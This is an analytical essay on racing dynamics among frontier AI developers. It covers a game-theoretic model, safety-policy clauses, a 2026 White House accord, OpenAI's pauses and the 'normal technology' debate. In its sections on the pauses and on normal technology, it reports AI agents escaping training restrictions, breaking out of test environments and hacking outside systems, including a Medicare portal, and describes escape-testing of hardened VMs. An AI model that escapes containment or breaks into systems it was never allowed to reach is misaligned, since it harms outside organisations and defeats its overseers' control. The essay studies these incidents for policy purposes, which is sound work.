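*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models a race among three developers in one country and separates its causes. The race begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer chooses what share of its computing power to spend on making AI more capable. Each chooses a larger share than the three would choose together, because a head start improves its chance of winning the market at the others' expense, and because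 it weighs only its own loss from a catastrophe that would ruin all three.

A developer accepts another month of delay only if the extra safety research lowers the hazard, added up over the whole race, by at least

*nr* + κ(*n* − 1)π.

Here *n* is the number of developers, *r* is the monthly discount rate, κ measures how much a month's head start improves the odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of the industry's value. Gan sets *n* = 3, *r* = 0.25%, κ = 7.5% and π = 1/2, which gives 0.75% + 7.5% = 8.25%. Developers acting together would accept the month's delay for a reduction of 0.25%, because one of them wins the prize whatever pace they choose.

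| | Computing power spent on capability | Chance of catastrophe | Computing power spent on capability if a race carries a 25% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 50% | 75% | 50% |
| No prize for speed | 0.33% | 12% | 5.2% |
| Each developer counts the harm to all three | 3.1% | 33% | 3.1% |
| Common rule on speed | 0.06% | 6% | 0.72% |

The share of the danger that comes from the prize depends on which of the two causes Gan removes first. Removing the prize first closes 91% of the gap between the race and the common rule, but removing it after developers have begun to count the harm to everyone closes only 39%. The average of the two orders is 65%, or 44% if a race carries a 25% risk.

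The prize's large role is partly an assumption. Gan chooses κ so that racing developers spend half their computing power on capability. This shows how strong commercial competition would have to be to explain such a fast race, but not how strong it actually is. The model also places every developer in one country, so it can't be used to compare domestic rivals with foreign ones.

The best common rule lengthens the race from 18 months to 69. If the rule may add no more than 12 months, the risk falls only from 75% to 47%. The United States could probably stop for only three to nine months before China caught up, which suggests that a purely domestic rule could not achieve most of the improvement.

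American companies could probably slow down together by some weeks or months without losing to China, but they are not doing so. Competition with each other seems to explain this better than fear of China does.

### Promises that depend on competitors

Some companies have written this competition into their safety policies. The 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards during development once a model reaches a "Critical" level of dangerous ability, even if OpenAI never releases the model. Another clause lets the company lower its safeguards if a competitor releases a comparably dangerous system without similar protection. OpenAI would first have to confirm the release, announce the change to its safeguards and judge that the change did not meaningfully add to the overall risk. It would also have to remain more careful than the competitor.

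Anthropic's 2024 Responsible Scaling Policy had a similar clause, because Anthropic reasoned that it would add little to a danger someone else had already created. Anthropic promised to press the US government for regulation if it used the clause. Neither clause depends on the competitor's nationality, so an American company could trigger either one as easily as a Chinese company.

Anthropic had also promised to pause training if its models' capabilities outgrew its ability to control them. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), the company weakened that promise in February 2026, basing its argument on what happens when one developer pauses to put safety measures in place and others do not.

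Gan's figures give that argument some support. If one of the three developers slows to the pace of the common rule, the other two reduce the share of computing power they devote to capability only from 50% to 35%. The risk falls to 57%, and this drop is 27% of the one a rule for everyone would achieve. That is still a large benefit from one company, if it could survive commercially.

### The White House accord

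On September 29, 2026, Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control that companies with frontier models should set up:

1. Internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they are aligned, and keep them from hacking systems in unintended ways.
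2. An internal team that checks these controls and makes sure the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator.
4. An independent committee of the company's board that receives reports from all of them.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. The accord creates no legal duties or penalties, does not require companies to publish audit results, and does not limit how fast they develop AI. Trump called it "morally binding". Its text says that laws might follow, and Amodei told reporters the accord was only "a start", according to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

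The day before the signing, OpenAI, one of the signatories, wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. The accord has no such condition. On the day of the signing, as Basu notes, the *New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. An audit team would not have prevented that unless the board committee could overrule executives.

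Gan expects the race to stay as fast under the accord, because each company would still gain as much from speed. But audits might push companies to put more computing power into safety. In the model, if every developer raised that share from 5% to 25%, the risk would fall from 75% to 54%. It would fall further if developers did not respond by racing harder. With a common rule on speed, the same 25% share would bring the risk down to 4%. The model leaves out how well the audits work, and good audits could find a flaw that more computing power would not reveal.

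Companies might agree on a slower pace among themselves. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that Altman told staff in September that OpenAI might coordinate a voluntary pause with its rivals. But competition law restricts what rivals can agree about their products, and Gan notes that even the accord's regular meetings on standards may raise antitrust concerns. A government would probably have to set the pace, or at least authorise the companies to do it.

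### Why governments leave companies free

Defenders of the dependence claim reply that governments decline to bind their companies because they fear foreign rivals. American officials have often cited China when arguing against regulation. A foreign rival can also hinder a government that wants to act, as one of Gan's remedies shows. If every American developer published its capability research immediately, none could get ahead of the others, and in the model they would slow down as much as under the common rule, but Chinese developers could read the research too.

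The reply explains only part of American policy. Three days after the signing, The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reported that the president had turned down such cooperation, despite the progress at his summit with Xi. If he left companies alone only because he feared China, he should welcome a deal that restrained China as well. His general dislike of regulation probably matters too, so a deal would mainly make it easier for a government that already wanted domestic rules to adopt them.

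### How hard alignment would have to be

Another objection is that the outcome depends on whether researchers can make AI safe, which diplomacy cannot do. An international deal matters most if alignment is neither easy nor impossible.

Suppose that the necessary safety work could take anything from one month to 100 years, with each doubling of the time equally likely. Suppose also that the United States could stop for six months before China caught up, and would use all six for safety. In this invented example there is a 25% chance that the work fits into those six months and no deal is needed. The chance that a deal makes the difference depends on how much time it adds:

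| Extra time from a deal | Chance that it makes the difference |
|---|---|
| 1 month, as in MacAskill's convention | 2% |
| 1 year | 15% |
| 10 years, as in Plan A | 43% |

There is a 32% chance that the safety work would take more than ten extra years. People would then need a longer-lasting halt, which rival states would also have to join. The objection is therefore strongest if the work is easy, but even then it is weaker if the United States would not use its lead to work on safety.

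Gan varies the difficulty in another way, by changing how much a month of safety research achieves:

| Productivity of safety research, compared with the main case | Risk in a race | Risk under a common rule | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 times | 89% | 7% | 82 points |
| The same | 75% | 6% | 69 points |
| 1.5 times | 59% | 4% | 55 points |
| Twice | 44% | 4% | 40 points |

The common rule helps less as safety research gets easier, but it still helps a great deal when research is twice as productive. If safety research achieves nothing, slowing down makes matters worse, because people live longer alongside dangerous systems they have learned nothing about controlling. The model does not include the option of never building these systems.

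Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, doubt that solving alignment would be enough. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on November 30, they call for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, quotes their reason, that even perfectly aligned AI "vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control". If they are right, rivals would need shared limits even if alignment were solved. That conclusion is less certain than the worry behind it. A system that did what people intended would presumably stop when they told it to, but people might no longer understand enough to know when to stop it.

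### OpenAI's two pauses

OpenAI stopped some of its most advanced work twice in 2026, without a treaty and without waiting for its competitors.

| | August | September |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | The break-in at Hugging Face, and signs that a new model, Astra, had reached the "Critical" level in hacking | An agent in training got past internet restrictions and reached a public chatbot |
| What stopped | Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release | Training, evaluation and tool-based use of the most capable models |
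| Length | Two weeks | September 20 to October 1 |

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the first pause. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) describes the second, and OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* gives its dates.

These pauses count against the strictest form of the dependence claim, that no one in a race will give up speed for control. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), the August pause was the first time OpenAI had halted any development over safety, and its own policy had committed it to pausing at the Critical level. So a written promise with no law behind it changed what the company did. OpenAI also estimated that its new monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models, and reported "great cost and delays" to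 its research from new security measures.

But the pauses lasted only about 25 days in total, while Kokotajlo thinks alignment will probably take more than a year. The August pause also covered only part of OpenAI's training, although the company kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. By September 11 Astra was on sale, and demand was so heavy that OpenAI had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan.

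On August 18 OpenAI described new network controls, designed so that breaking into one part of its systems would not by itself open a way to the internet. They did not prevent an agent from escaping about a month later, in September. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published in October, describes a move to offline training. OpenAI's own AI agents tested the new defences and found ways to escape from hardened virtual machines and new routes to the internet. Finding such holes before a model uses them is progress on containment, but it does not show what the model would do if it got out.

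OpenAI also had selfish reasons to stop. Its agents had broken into another company's systems, and another attack could have brought lawsuits or regulation. A developer that paused to prevent a more distant danger would have less of this kind of incentive. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) reports the company's view that the pause hurt its competitive position and that a developer holding back alone can fall behind. OpenAI is not a neutral source on this, because it benefits if its competitors accept the same limits. A harder test would be a pause of many months while a close rival took its customers, and no leading developer has tried that.

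### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think people have more time than either side of this argument assumes. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish between inventing an AI method, building products with it, and getting organisations to change how they work. They expect the last step to take decades. Factory owners needed about 40 years to get the full benefit of electric motors, because they had to redesign their buildings and reorganise their workers.

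Narayanan and Kapoor expect organisations to keep control of AI with familiar methods, such as audits, monitoring and giving each system no more access than it needs. They would rather make society resilient than try to keep powerful AI in a few hands. If they are right, countries racing to build AI are wrong to fear that a rival with a lead of a few months could dominate them.

They have since made the claim more precise. In September 2025 they wrote that AI's benefits and risks arise when people deploy it, not when developers build it. That November they published a list of points of agreement with Kokotajlo and his colleagues, including that AGI in a strong sense would not be a normal technology if developers built and deployed it soon. Their disagreement with the AI Futures Project is therefore largely about whether developers will build and deploy such AGI soon.

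Some events of 2026 fit Narayanan and Kapoor's view. OpenAI had to turn away paying customers because it lacked computing power, the sort of physical limit that slows the spread of a technology. The known break-ins by AI agents did limited damage. OpenAI responded much as Narayanan and Kapoor recommend, by monitoring its models more closely and reducing their access.

The break-ins are harder to fit with the idea that risk arrives with deployment. The agent that entered the Australian Medicare portal was internal. Mascellino notes that in four cases Anthropic reported, Claude models reached other organisations' systems from test environments. None of these AI systems had to be widely adopted before it harmed an outsider. A slow rollout to hospitals and banks gives little protection against a model that escapes while its developer is still testing it.

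Institutions also moved slowly compared with the models. Australia's leaders learned of the Medicare breach about three months after it happened. OpenAI took less time than that to identify Astra as possibly Critical, pause, and put the model on sale.

The forecast that AI will take decades to transform the economy could still be right. But loss of control could come from a few very capable systems inside a few companies, long before most businesses have reorganised around AI. Narayanan and Kapoor also exclude military AI from their analysis, and that is where rival states have the strongest reason to adopt new systems quickly.

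### When a weak agreement does harm

An agreement that does little can still persuade people that someone has dealt with the problem. David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, responded to the White House accord by saying that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, and Basu says he treated the accord as if the job were done. The incident channel between Washington and Beijing could have the same effect if officials cite it as a reason not to regulate.

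Suppose an agreement cuts the risk by a fraction *a*, and the confidence it creates leads people to drop other precautions, which raises the remaining risk by a fraction *b*. The agreement does harm overall if

*b* > *a*/(1 − *a*).

Overconfidence can cancel the benefit of a weak agreement much more easily than that of a strong one. An agreement that cuts the risk by 10% does net harm if overconfidence then raises the remaining risk by more than about 11%. An agreement that cuts the risk by half still helps unless overconfidence at least doubles the remaining risk.

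Something like this happened with nuclear weapons. In 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union banned nuclear tests everywhere except underground. The treaty greatly reduced radioactive fallout, which had worried people most, and the American public's fear of nuclear weapons faded. But the treaty did not stop either superpower from improving its weapons, and both carried out more tests after it than they had before.

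One reason to sign modest agreements anyway is that they can be expanded. In the same decade, Washington and Moscow followed their hotline with an agreement to report nuclear accidents to each other. A weak agreement on AI is more likely to be expanded if outsiders can see how little it covers. The companies could publish what their auditors find, and the two governments could publish how many warnings pass through their channel each year, even if the number is zero.
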